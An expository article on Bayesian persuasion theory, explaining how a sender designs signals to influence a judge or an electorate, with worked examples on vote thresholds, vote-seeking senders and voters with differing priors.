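# Persuading voters of different types: how vote thresholds and limits on messages shape the best signal

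## How a sender persuades by choosing a signal

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing a decision by choosing what information the decision-maker will receive. A sender wants a particular decision from a receiver, whose preferred decision depends on a fact that neither of them knows yet. The sender can design a test, an inquiry or a report whose result the receiver will see, but may not pay, threaten or lie. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, which the receiver is assumed to apply without error.

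A government that wants to win a referendum, or a chief executive who needs a board to approve a merger, must persuade several receivers at once. These voters may start from different beliefs, want different things, or need different amounts of evidence before they vote yes. The number of yes votes needed also matters. The theory of persuading voters builds on the case of a single receiver, and most later work uses the form of that case worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

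### The model

The state is the unknown fact, and it takes one of finitely many values. The sender and receiver start with the same belief about it, called the prior, which gives every state positive probability. The sender then chooses a signal, which is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. With two states and two messages, a signal is much like a medical test, which is fully described by how often it comes out positive for sick people and how often it does for healthy people.

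The order of events, as Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets it out, is that the sender picks the signal in public, chance determines the state, and chance then draws a message with the probabilities that the signal prescribes for that state. The receiver sees the message and forms a new belief, the posterior. Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and π(s | ω) for the probability of message s in that state. Bayes' rule gives

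posterior probability of ω after s = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) ÷ (overall probability of s).

She then takes whichever action gives her the highest expected utility at that posterior. If two actions tie, the model assumes she takes the one the sender prefers. This assumption is partly for convenience, but it also guarantees that a best signal exists. Without it, the sender could often get as close as he liked to the best payoff but not reach it.

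The model assumes that the sender commits to a signal before learning anything and that the receiver sees its true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the same outcomes arise if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold some of it, as long as whatever he reports is verifiable. They also show that no other communication game would give him a higher payoff than he gets with commitment. How often real senders can commit in this way is disputed.

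### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. The prosecutor and the judge both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation (which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena, what to ask an expert witness), and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

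Without an investigation the judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. An investigation that settles the question makes her convict 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results, i (for "innocent") and g (for "guilty"), with these probabilities:

| | message i | message g |
|---|---|---|
| defendant guilty | 0 | 1 |
| defendant innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |

Of 100 such defendants, all 30 guilty ones produce g, while 40 of the 70 innocent ones produce i and the other 30 produce g. A judge who sees g knows that the defendant is one of 60 people, half of them guilty. Her belief that the defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5, so she convicts. A judge who sees i is sure of innocence and acquits. The conviction rate is 60 percent, twice what full disclosure would give, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and knows why the prosecutor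 chose this investigation.

No other investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only at beliefs of 0.5 or more, so on average at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. The same argument applies to any receiver who says yes only at a belief of at least t. If the prior p is below t, the highest probability of a yes that the sender can achieve is p/t.

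The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 defendants she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. A lone receiver can never lose from a signal, since she is free to ignore it, but here only the prosecutor benefits.

### Which beliefs a signal can produce

Searching through all possible investigations is impractical, so Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify the problem by working with the posteriors a signal produces and how often each occurs. The only restriction is Bayes plausibility, which requires that the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior.

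Under any signal, the average posterior probability of a state ω equals its prior probability μ₀(ω). Let τ(s) be the overall probability of message s. By Bayes' rule, τ(s) times the posterior probability of ω after s equals π(s | ω) μ₀(ω), the probability that ω and s occur together. Summed over all messages, the left side is the average posterior probability of ω, and the right side is μ₀(ω) because the message probabilities within a state sum to 1.

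The converse is what gives the sender his freedom. Take any list of posteriors μₛ with weights τ(s) that average to the prior. A signal that produces them is

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(s) ÷ μ₀(ω).

The numerators sum over s to μ₀(ω), since the posteriors average to the prior, so the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and this is a valid signal. Multiplying the probability of message s in each state by μ₀(ω) and adding over states gives τ(s), the intended frequency, because the probabilities within a single posterior sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the belief after s is then μₛ, which completes the proof. For the prosecutor, posteriors 0 and 0.5 with weights 0.4 and 0.6 give π(g | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 and π(g | guilty) = 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1, as in the table above.

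A rational receiver's belief does not change on average, so if a judge's prior is 0.3, the sender cannot move her to 0.5 every time. He could give her beliefs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, because those average to 0.3. The sender controls how spread out the beliefs are, and he can gain from spreading them when the receiver's behaviour does not change linearly with her belief.

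### Reading the best signal off a graph

The receiver's posterior μ determines her action and the sender's expected payoff, written v̂(μ). For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The sender chooses a Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors that maximizes the average of v̂.

With two states, we can find the sender's best payoff on a graph of v̂ against the belief. A signal that produces two posteriors corresponds to a straight line joining two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior. The line's height at the prior is the sender's payoff from that signal, because the weights that average the posteriors to the prior also average the payoffs. The sender's best payoff is the greatest height any such line reaches at the prior, or v̂ at the prior if no line is higher there.

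The concave closure of v̂, written V, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂ everywhere. At any prior μ₀, V(μ₀) is the value of the best signal, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) exceeds v̂(μ₀). The best support is the set of posteriors that the best signal produces. These are the beliefs at which the straight piece of V over the prior touches the graph of v̂. If they are l and h, with l < h, the signal produces h with probability (μ₀ − l) ÷ (h − l). In the courtroom example, V equals 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 above it. At a prior of 0.3, V is 0.6 and the straight piece touches v̂ at 0 and 0.5, so the signal produces the posterior 0.5 with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

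If v̂ is concave, no spread in beliefs helps the sender, so he may as well reveal nothing. He should reveal everything if v̂ is convex, because every spread then helps. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist and a politician who sets policy equal to her expectation of the socially best policy. The lobbyist's ideal policy puts weight α on the socially best policy and 1 − α on a fixed extreme one. Apart from terms that no signal can change, his payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation. He should therefore commission a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study if it is below, however extreme the fixed policy is.

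The working-paper version, Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), has an example with an in-between shape. A university designs a midterm review for an assistant professor who is either a low type (1) or a high type (2). Her research quality is her effort, between 0 and 1, times her type, and she gets tenure if quality reaches 3/2. Only the high type can reach it, and only with effort of at least 3/4. She dislikes effort, so she makes none if the probability she assigns to being the high type is below 3/8. Her effort is 3/4 when that probability is between 3/8 and 3/4, and equals the probability when it is above 3/4. The university wants to maximize expected quality. Its payoff is 0 when the probability is below 3/8, jumps to about 1.03 at 3/8, and rises to 2 when she is certain she is the high type.

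The concave closure has two straight pieces, one from 0 to 3/8 and one from 3/8 to 1. At a prior of 0.3, the best review raises her belief to 3/8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise tells her that she is the low type, for an expected quality of 0.825. Always revealing her type would give 0.6, and revealing nothing would give 0. At a prior of 0.6, the best posteriors are 3/8 and 1, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. Within each piece, changing the prior changes only the probabilities of the two posteriors. When the prior rises past 3/8, the best review switches from sometimes giving definite bad news to sometimes giving definite good news.

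### Where the method comes from

The mathematics is older than the persuasion problem. From 1966 to 1968 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists that included the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. According to Kamenica, one worry was that the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from American conduct in a series of arms control talks. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a zero-sum game that two players repeat forever, where only one player knows which of several possible games they are playing, and he reveals what he knows if he acts on it.

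Their solution was partial revelation. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents one of their examples, with two equally likely games. If the informed player openly plays according to what he knows, the opponent learns which game it is and can hold him to 0 a round in the long run. If he ignores his knowledge, he also gets 0. He does better by choosing one of two rows at random, picking the first with probability 3/4 in one game and 1/4 in the other, and then playing the chosen row forever. The opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there, and the informed player secures 1 a round. In general, he can guarantee himself the concave closure of what he would get by ignoring his information. The result that he can produce any beliefs that average to the prior is called the "splitting lemma" in that literature, and it is the converse half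 of Bayes plausibility.

Aumann and Maschler's problem is not quite the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's, as Forges (2019) explains in *Games with incomplete information*. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state when he moves and has made no commitment, so he must be willing to play every move that his lottery might select. Forges objects to Kamenica and Gentzkow's remark that the equilibrium concept in those games implicitly allows for commitment. She also points out that much of the work in analysing the repeated game is showing that the informed player cannot get more than the concave closure, though he sometimes can when the number of rounds is finite. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) showed that the informed player can still guarantee the concave closure with payoffs other than long-run averages, but that the game may then have no value, so the opponent cannot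 always keep him from getting more.

For decades the technique was used only in the theory of repeated games. Kamenica thinks it took a model with an explicit choice of signal to prompt the applications. He also mentions an earlier paper, by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2007), in which the sender chooses only how many times to run one fixed test. The concave closure doesn't solve that sender's problem, because it works only if the sender can choose from all signals.

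### What the best posteriors have in common

Graphs are of little use beyond three states, but two properties of the courtroom solution carry over to larger problems. They are easier to see with a worse investigation. Suppose the prosecutor orders a test that is right 80 percent of the time for both guilty and innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, 24 guilty and 14 innocent ones test positive. After a positive result, the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability about 0.63, and she convicts all 38. After a negative result, that probability is about 0.10.

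The test produces fewer convictions than it could, for two reasons. First, six guilty defendants test negative and go free, because the judge acquits at a belief of 0.10 just as she would at 0. If the test caught them as well, she would convict 44 people at a belief of about 0.68. Second, she needs a belief of only 0.5 to convict, so 16 more innocent defendants could test positive, bringing the total to 60 convictions.

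The point about acquittals holds more generally. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the sender's worst action, she is certain that it is right, meaning that she gives probability zero to any state in which it is not her only best choice. An action is worst here if the sender likes it strictly less than every other action in every state. Suppose the receiver gave positive probability to a state in which the worst action was not her only best choice. The sender could split the message in two, with one part announcing that state whenever it is the true one and the other covering the rest. After the announcement she would do something he likes better, and after the other part she could do nothing he likes less, so the original signal was not optimal. The action must be worst in every state because a sender whose ranking of actions changes with the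 state might dislike what the receiver does once she knows the truth.

Under an optimal signal, when the receiver takes any action other than the one the sender likes least, she is typically indifferent between it and some other action. If she strictly preferred the sender's favorite action, such as conviction, he could move her posterior slightly towards the prior without changing what she does, and a posterior nearer the prior can occur more often. If she strictly preferred an action in the middle of his ranking, he could split that posterior into a nearby belief, at which she acts as before, and a distant one, at which she takes an action he prefers. Either change would raise his payoff, so the original signal would not have been optimal.

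This needs more conditions than the certainty result:

- The sender must gain from persuasion in the first place. At a prior of 0.7 the judge convicts without any investigation, strictly prefers to, and the prosecutor has no reason to disturb her.
- The posterior must give every state positive probability, or else lead to an action the sender cannot improve on. A judge who is certain of innocence is not indifferent about acquitting.
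- The receiver must have finitely many actions. With a continuum of them the theorem says only that some other action comes arbitrarily close to being as good for her.
- The sender's own preferences must not contain a particular kind of tie, in which an action that he would never want to change gives him, at some belief, exactly what the receiver's different choice there gives him. Any slight change in his preferences removes such a tie.

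The best signal is also fragile because it leaves the judge indifferent after g. Even slight further evidence would then benefit her, and if she has private information, the sender no longer knows exactly what would make her indifferent, so the result fails.

### How many messages the sender needs

Two messages were enough for the prosecutor. In general, a sender needs no more messages than the number of actions the receiver has or the number of states, whichever is smaller.

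The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, because it can merge all messages that lead to the same action into one that recommends that action. The receiver's belief after the merged message is an average of her beliefs after the original messages. An action that is best for her at each of those beliefs is also best at their average, so she follows the recommendation.

The shape of V explains why a best signal needs no more messages than there are states. With two states, V consists of points on v̂ and straight segments between two such points, so two posteriors always reach it. With three states the flat pieces are triangles, and with n states they have n corners. Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets gives a bound of n + 1 posteriors, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010), in the web appendix to *Bayesian Persuasion*, use a sharper version that applies because the region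 under the graph of v̂ is connected. The bound cannot be lower in general, because each state needs its own message if the only best signal reveals the state completely. The bound applies only to best signals, since a sender who wanted to hit a lower payoff exactly might need one more message.

The graph and the bound by states also apply to a group of voters who all see the same message. At each common belief, v̂ is the sender's payoff from the proposal passing or failing. The merging argument does not carry over as easily. One person who prefers yes at two beliefs also prefers it at every belief between them, but an electorate may pass a proposal at two beliefs and reject it at their average, because a different majority supports it at each of the two.

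## Vote thresholds when there are two possible states

Suppose that a proposal is either good or bad, that voters agree on which state makes it good, and that everyone sees the same message. Their common belief is then a single number μ, the probability that the proposal is good. Voters may still disagree about how much is at stake. If passing a good proposal is worth g to a voter, compared with rejecting it, and passing a bad one costs her b, she votes yes when gμ is at least b(1 − μ). Her threshold is therefore

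t = b ÷ (g + b).

A voter who would lose four times as much from a bad proposal as she would gain from a good one has a threshold of 0.8. If she would lose as much as she would gain, her threshold is 0.5, the same as the judge's in the courtroom example. The voters here all start from the same prior, because finding thresholds for voters with different priors takes an extra step.

### One step or a staircase

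In an example electorate, 30 percent of voters have a threshold of 0.4, 30 percent have a threshold of 0.5, and 40 percent have a threshold of 0.8.

| Belief that the proposal is good | Share voting yes | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 0 | fails | fails |
| from 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 30% | fails | fails |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 60% | passes | fails |
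| 0.8 or more | 100% | passes | passes |

A sender who only wants the proposal to pass gets 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so his payoff has a single step, at 0.5 under a simple majority and at 0.8 under a two-thirds rule. A sender who wants as many votes as possible gets a payoff equal to the share of voters who vote yes. This payoff has one step for each voter type, and each step is as high as that type's share of the voters.

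In *Informational Autocrats, Diverse Societies*, Molavi and Gitmez (2024) study an autocrat who controls the media and wants as many citizens as possible to support him. The staircase also fits a sender who faces one voter and doesn't know her threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender can average his payoff over the types she might be, so a step up to 60 percent would mean a 60 percent chance that she says yes.

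### Why only one voter matters for winning

Under a simple majority, a sender who wants to win has the same problem as the prosecutor. At the same prior of 0.3, his best posteriors are again 0 and 0.5, and the proposal passes 60 percent of the time. When it passes, 60 percent of voters vote yes, so the expected vote share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. The voters with a threshold of 0.8 vote no after either message.

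Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, solved this problem for any number of voters and any k-vote rule. The solution depends on tₖ, the k-th lowest of the n voters' thresholds. If the prior p is at least tₖ, the proposal passes without any information. Otherwise, the sender persuades the marginal voter, whose threshold is tₖ, as if she decided alone, and he wins with probability p/tₖ.

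This works because everyone who sees the message holds the same belief, so anyone with a lower threshold votes yes whenever the marginal voter does. There are therefore at least k yes votes exactly when she votes yes, and the win set is every belief from tₖ upwards. With more than two states, or with voters who disagree about which state is good, voters may not be ordered this way, and different messages can win with different majorities.

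A voter also learns nothing about the proposal from supposing that her vote is decisive, because the others acted on the same message she saw. If passing takes more than one vote, everybody voting no whatever the message is technically an equilibrium, since no single voter can change the result. Wang rules it out by assuming that people don't use voting strategies that can never help them and sometimes hurt them. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, likewise assume that people vote for the option they strictly prefer.

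Alonso and Câmara show that one representative voter can stand in for the electorate whenever all voters rank the states in the same order, from worst to best for the proposal. Voters always do so when there are two states and they agree which one is good, and the representative voter is then an actual member of the electorate. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2024), in *Publicly Persuading Voters*, also base their analysis on the pivotal voter's choice. Their analysis covers any supermajority rule and senders who may care about voters' welfare.

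Changing any other voter's threshold doesn't affect the sender's chance of winning, as long as it stays on the same side of the marginal voter's threshold. In the example, the sender would use the same signal if the 40 percent with a threshold of 0.8 instead had a threshold of 0.51, or if they opposed the proposal even when they knew it was good.

Forcing the sender to test more often doesn't help the voters either. Wang shows that a sender who must run his test three times, independently, and publish every result can choose a weaker test and win just as often. Only three favourable results then persuade the marginal voter. A bad proposal gets a favourable result in each run with probability 0.754, and in all three with probability 0.754³, or about 3/7, the same as in a single run of the original test.

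### What happens when the rule requires more votes

Of ten voters in the same proportions, three have a threshold of 0.4, three have a threshold of 0.5 and four have a threshold of 0.8. The prior is still 0.3, and the sender wants only to win.

| Votes required | Marginal voter's threshold | Chance of passing | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.4 | 75% | 22.5% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.5 | 60% | 36% |
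| 7 to 10 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Requiring more votes lowers the sender's chance of winning only when it changes the marginal voter's threshold. His chance stays at 60 percent as the requirement rises from four votes to six, then falls to 37.5 percent at seven, the step from a simple majority to two-thirds.

The voters gain from the stricter rule, including those who would have accepted weaker evidence. A good proposal always passes under every rule in the table, because the best signal always gives it a favourable message. A bad one passes with probability 3/7 when six votes are enough, and with probability 3/28 when seven are needed. If we measure each voter's payoff in units that make g + b equal to 1, her expected gain over keeping the status quo is

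p(1 − t/tₖ),

which rises with tₖ for every voter with a threshold t above 0. Under a simple majority, the three types get 0.06, 0 and −0.18, in order of threshold. Under a two-thirds rule they get 0.15, about 0.11 and 0. Alonso and Câmara prove that every voter prefers unanimity to any other k-vote rule if all voters rank the states in the same order and would vote alike if they knew the state.

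### Seeking votes instead of victory

A sender who wants votes has to weigh how many people a message persuades against how often he can send it. With a prior of 0.3 and the original three types, he can produce a belief of 0.4 with probability 0.75 and win 30 percent of the vote, for an average of 22.5 percent. He can produce a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and win 60 percent of the vote, for an average of 36 percent. He can produce a belief of 0.8 with probability 0.375 and win every vote, for an average of 37.5 percent.

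The best signal for vote share therefore has posteriors 0 and 0.8. Compared with the best signal for winning, it raises vote share by 1.5 percentage points but, under a simple majority, lowers the chance of passing from 60 to 37.5 percent. On the graph, the concave closure is a straight line from 0 to the top of the staircase at 0.8. At a belief of 0.5, its height is 0.625, just above the step's height of 0.6.

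The conflict is sharper at a prior of 0.6, where the proposal would pass by simple majority without any information. A sender who wants to win says nothing and always gets 60 percent of the vote. A sender who wants to maximise votes would still use posteriors 0 and 0.8, which give him all the votes with probability 0.75 and none otherwise. His average vote share rises to 75 percent, but he loses a quarter of the time.

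Many senders presumably care about both winning and vote share. Suppose that a sender with a prior of 0.3 puts weight w on winning by simple majority and 1 − w on vote share. His expected payoff is 0.6w + 0.36(1 − w) from posteriors 0 and 0.5, and it is 0.375 for any w from posteriors 0 and 0.8. He prefers the first pair when w is above 1/16, so in this electorate even a slight concern for winning leads him to choose the same signal as a sender who cares only about winning.

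The sender might instead want to maximize his expected vote share while keeping at least a 50 percent chance of winning. *Information design possibility set* (Zhong 2018) gives a method for such problems. The combinations of expected payoffs that signals can achieve form a convex set, and the sender can find points on its edge by taking the concave closure of a weighted sum of the payoffs. Zhong assumes continuous payoffs, and the payoffs here are step functions, but the set is still convex because the sender can randomize between two signals. Here he should use the signal with posteriors 0 and 0.5 with probability 5/9, and the signal with posteriors 0 and 0.8 with probability 4/9. Overall, this produces a belief of 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.8 with probability 1/6, and his expected vote share is about 36.7 percent. He needs three messages, one more than he would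 need without the condition on winning.

### A best signal that never reveals the state

In the examples so far, the unfavourable message proves that the proposal is bad. This is not always best for a sender who wants votes. Suppose the middle group has a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so that 60 percent of voters have a threshold of 0.4 and 40 percent a threshold of 0.8. The prior is 0.6.

If the sender reveals nothing, he gets 60 percent of the vote. With posteriors 0 and 0.8 he gets 75 percent on average. His best signal produces posteriors 0.4 and 0.8 with probability 1/2 each:

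| | weak message | strong message |
|---|---|---|
| proposal good | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| proposal bad | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Everyone votes yes after the strong message, and the 60 percent still vote yes after the weak one, so the average yes vote is 80 percent. If he made the weak message any more damaging, he would lose all of those voters. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that receivers are certain of the state whenever they take the sender's worst action doesn't apply here, because no message leads everyone to vote no.

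Under a simple majority, the proposal passes after both messages, so the sender gains the extra votes without lowering the chance of passage. Under a two-thirds rule, it passes only after the strong message, which is sent half of the time. A sender who wants to win would then go back to posteriors of 0 and 0.8, which give a 75 percent chance of passage.

Molavi and Gitmez find a similar pattern in divided societies, where many citizens have very low thresholds and many have very high ones. The autocrat does best with media that often criticize him, since his supporters stay with him through bad news and the sceptics believe the occasional good news. They illustrate this with Kazakhstan, where the government invited six well-known bloggers to visit the town of Zhanaozen after protests and riots there in December 2011. Most of the bloggers called themselves independent, and their reports reassured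 readers more than the state broadcasters could. The episode illustrates the theory but does not show that the government had designed its media with this in mind.

### Which thresholds the sender uses

A sender who wants votes should never leave voters with a belief strictly between two neighbouring thresholds. In the electorate with three types, for example, a belief of 0.6 wins 60 percent of the vote. The sender can split it into beliefs of 0.5 and 0.8, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The first still wins 60 percent and the second wins everyone, so his average share rises to about 73 percent. He can also split any belief below the lowest threshold into 0 and that threshold. Above the highest threshold, he already has every vote and doesn't need to reveal anything.

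So there is always a best signal that uses only the belief 0, the voters' thresholds and, if the prior is high enough that the sender need not persuade further, the prior itself. A sender who wants to win needs only one of these thresholds, the marginal voter's. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, credits the general version of this result to Elliot Lipnowski and Laurent Mathevet (2017). Each action a receiver can take is her best choice over some region of beliefs, and the sender need only consider the extreme points of these regions. With two states, the regions are intervals and their extreme points are the endpoints.

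Mensch uses this to test whether anyone could have been persuading a decision-maker whose payoffs are known. In his example the prior is 0.5, and her choices show that she sometimes acted on a belief of 0.4 and sometimes on 0.8. She would take the same action at any belief between 0.2 and 0.6, so a sender could have replaced 0.4 with a mixture of 0.2 and 0.5 without changing what she did. But 0.5 is the prior, and a sender who benefits from persuasion could do better there by giving her more information. The original signal was therefore not optimal for any such sender.

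A vote-seeking sender uses the thresholds at the corners of the concave closure. The first corner above a belief of 0 is the threshold with the highest ratio of vote share to threshold. Each later corner is the higher threshold that gains the most extra votes per unit of extra belief, measured from the previous corner. The last corner is where everyone votes yes. For the three-type electorate, the ratios from a belief of 0 are 0.75, 1.2 and 1.25, so the only corner above 0 is at 0.8, where everyone votes yes. For the electorate with thresholds 0.4 and 0.8, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.25, so the corners are at 0.4 and 0.8.

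The best posteriors are the corners on either side of the prior. The sender gives up on voters whose thresholds are above the upper corner, because they vote no after every message. The sender can also skip a type's threshold and still get its votes after some messages. In the three-type electorate, voters with a threshold of 0.5 vote yes at a belief of 0.8, but the sender chose that belief to win over more sceptical voters.

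Two messages are enough, so the sender targets at most two thresholds at a time, however many types there are. This result depends on the messages being public. When receivers can hold different beliefs, some candidates for a best signal have infinitely many posteriors, according to *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020).

### How the prior and the mix of voters change the best signal

If a sender wants to win, his chance of winning rises in proportion to the prior until the prior reaches the marginal voter's threshold, after which he reveals nothing. If he wants votes, the prior can also change which voters he targets. In the electorate with thresholds 0.4 and 0.8, he uses posteriors 0 and 0.4 at any prior below 0.4. At a prior of 0.3, this gives him an average of 45 percent of the vote, with none from the sceptics, whose threshold is 0.8. Once the prior is above 0.4, he is sure of the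 60 percent of voters with the lower threshold and starts trying to persuade the sceptics too. In the three-type electorate, he uses 0 and 0.8 at every prior below 0.8, so his targets don't change.

Small changes in the size of each type can have a large effect on the best signal and on the chance that the proposal passes. In the three-type electorate, 60 percent of voters have thresholds of 0.5 or less. A vote-seeking sender with a prior of 0.3 prefers a belief of 0.8 to one of 0.5 as long as that share is below 62.5 percent. If three percent of the electorate moved from a threshold of 0.8 to one of 0.5, the share would be 63 percent, and he would switch to posteriors 0 and 0.5. His expected vote share would barely change, from 37.5 to 37.8 percent, but the chance that the proposal passes by simple majority would rise from 37.5 to 60 percent. A sender who slightly misjudges the electorate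 may therefore choose a signal very different from the best one while losing few votes on average.

A sender may not know the thresholds at all. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) considers a politician who wants to maximise the share of voters who approve and prepares for the least favourable electorate. With two states and a prior of at most 1/2, the paper shows that the politician's only best signal puts some probability on a belief of 0 and spreads the rest evenly over an interval that starts at 0. The politician spreads this probability because there are no known thresholds to aim at.

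## Voters who start from different beliefs

So far, the voters have differed in what they stand to gain or lose, but they and the sender have all started from the same prior. Voters often disagree about the facts as well. One may think that a new school policy has a 20 percent chance of working and another 45 percent, even though neither has seen evidence that the other lacks. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) worked out what a sender can achieve when he and a single receiver disagree in this way. They assume that the two know each other's priors, that both give every state a positive probability, and that they agree on how likely each message is in each state.

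### One belief fixes all the others

Take one person, perhaps the sender, as a reference. Write p₀(ω) for the reference person's prior and q₀(ω) for that person's posterior after some message, and pᵢ(ω) and qᵢ(ω) for those of voter i. Let rᵢ(ω) be the ratio of priors, pᵢ(ω) ÷ p₀(ω). Then

qᵢ(ω) = q₀(ω) rᵢ(ω) ÷ (sum over all states ω′ of q₀(ω′) rᵢ(ω′)).

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which makes q₀(ω) proportional to π(s | ω) p₀(ω). Multiplying q₀(ω) by rᵢ(ω) replaces p₀(ω) with pᵢ(ω), so the product is proportional to π(s | ω) pᵢ(ω), and therefore to voter i's posterior. Dividing by the sum over ω makes her probabilities add up to 1. Computing her posterior this way requires only the two priors and the reference person's posterior, whatever test produced the message.

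With two states it is easier to use odds, meaning the probability that the proposal is good divided by the probability that it is bad. A message multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the proposal is good divided by its probability if the proposal is bad. Hence

voter's new odds = reference person's new odds × (voter's prior odds ÷ reference person's prior odds).

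A message with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises one voter's belief from a prior of 0.2 to 0.5, and another's from a prior of 0.45 to about 0.77.

Laclau and Renou (2016) point out in *Public persuasion* that a sender who has to tell everyone the same thing loses control of the other receivers' beliefs once he has settled how one receiver's belief will move. In their example, a politician cannot convince some people that he is more right-wing than they had thought while convincing others that he is more left-wing. This depends on the state having one dimension. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that when voters are uncertain about several things, a public message can push two people's beliefs apart on all of them.

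The sender can still find his best signal with the concave closure after writing each voter's belief as a function of his own. Disagreement gives him no new signals to choose from. His posteriors must still average to his prior, but he may expect the voters' posteriors to average to something other than their priors.

### A different prior acts like a different threshold

A voter with prior p and threshold t votes yes when her odds reach t ÷ (1 − t). She therefore needs a message with a likelihood ratio of at least

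[t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)].

Anyone with the same required ratio votes the same way after every message. We can give all the voters one common prior and adjust their thresholds to make up for it. Take three voters with priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45, who all vote yes at a belief of 0.5:

| Voter's prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Equivalent threshold with a prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
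| 0.3 | 7/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 11/9 | 0.34 |

A pollster who saw only these people's votes could not tell whether the voter in the top row was pessimistic about the proposal or unusually worried about a mistake.

The same conversion works with any number of states. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara write δᵢ(ω) for what voter i gains, or loses, if the proposal passes in state ω. She votes yes when the sum of qᵢ(ω) δᵢ(ω) over all states is at least zero. Substituting the formula for qᵢ and dropping the denominator, which is positive, gives the condition that

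the sum over all states of q₀(ω) rᵢ(ω) δᵢ(ω) is at least 0.

This condition is still linear in the reference belief, so the beliefs at which she votes yes form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With three states, the boundary is a straight line across a triangle of beliefs. She behaves like a voter with the reference prior whose stakes in each state ω are multiplied by rᵢ(ω).

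Rescaling never turns a gain into a loss, but it can change the order in which a voter ranks the states. Suppose two voters would both lose 2 in state 1, lose 1 in state 2 and gain 2 in state 3. The first has the reference prior of 1/3 on each state. The second has priors of 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3, so her adjusted payoffs are −0.5, −1.75 and 2. After rescaling, state 1 is worst for the first voter and state 2 is worst for the second. The result that a single representative voter can stand in for the electorate requires voters to rank states in the same order, so it can fail when voters have different priors, even if their original payoffs are identical.

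### Three voters and two senders

Under simple majority, two of the three voters in the table can pass a proposal. The marginal voter has a prior of 0.3 and needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to vote yes. The sender's best signal has the same form as the prosecutor's investigation. A good proposal always produces the favourable message, and a bad one produces it with probability 3/7. After that message, the three voters believe the proposal is good with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.5 and 0.66, and the last two vote yes.

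A sender with a prior of 0.3 expects to win 60 percent of the time, as the prosecutor did. A sender with a prior of 0.6 uses the same signal and expects to win with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or about 77 percent. They agree on the signal because it is the best one in each state taken separately. A good proposal cannot pass more than every time. A bad one cannot pass more than 3/7 as often as a good one, because each message that wins must have a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3. How much weight a sender puts on each state therefore makes no difference. The same is true under the other voting rules:

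| Votes required | Chance that a bad proposal passes | Estimate of a sender with prior 0.3 | Estimate of a sender with prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/11 | 87% | 93% |
| 2 | 3/7 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 47.5% | 70% |

The sender with a prior of 0.6 thinks the proposal is probably good and the voters are too pessimistic. He still does better with the noisy signal than by revealing the truth, which he expects would win only 60 percent of the time. He expects the noisy signal to raise the marginal voter's belief from 0.3 to about 0.39 on average, while she expects her belief to stay at 0.3 on average.

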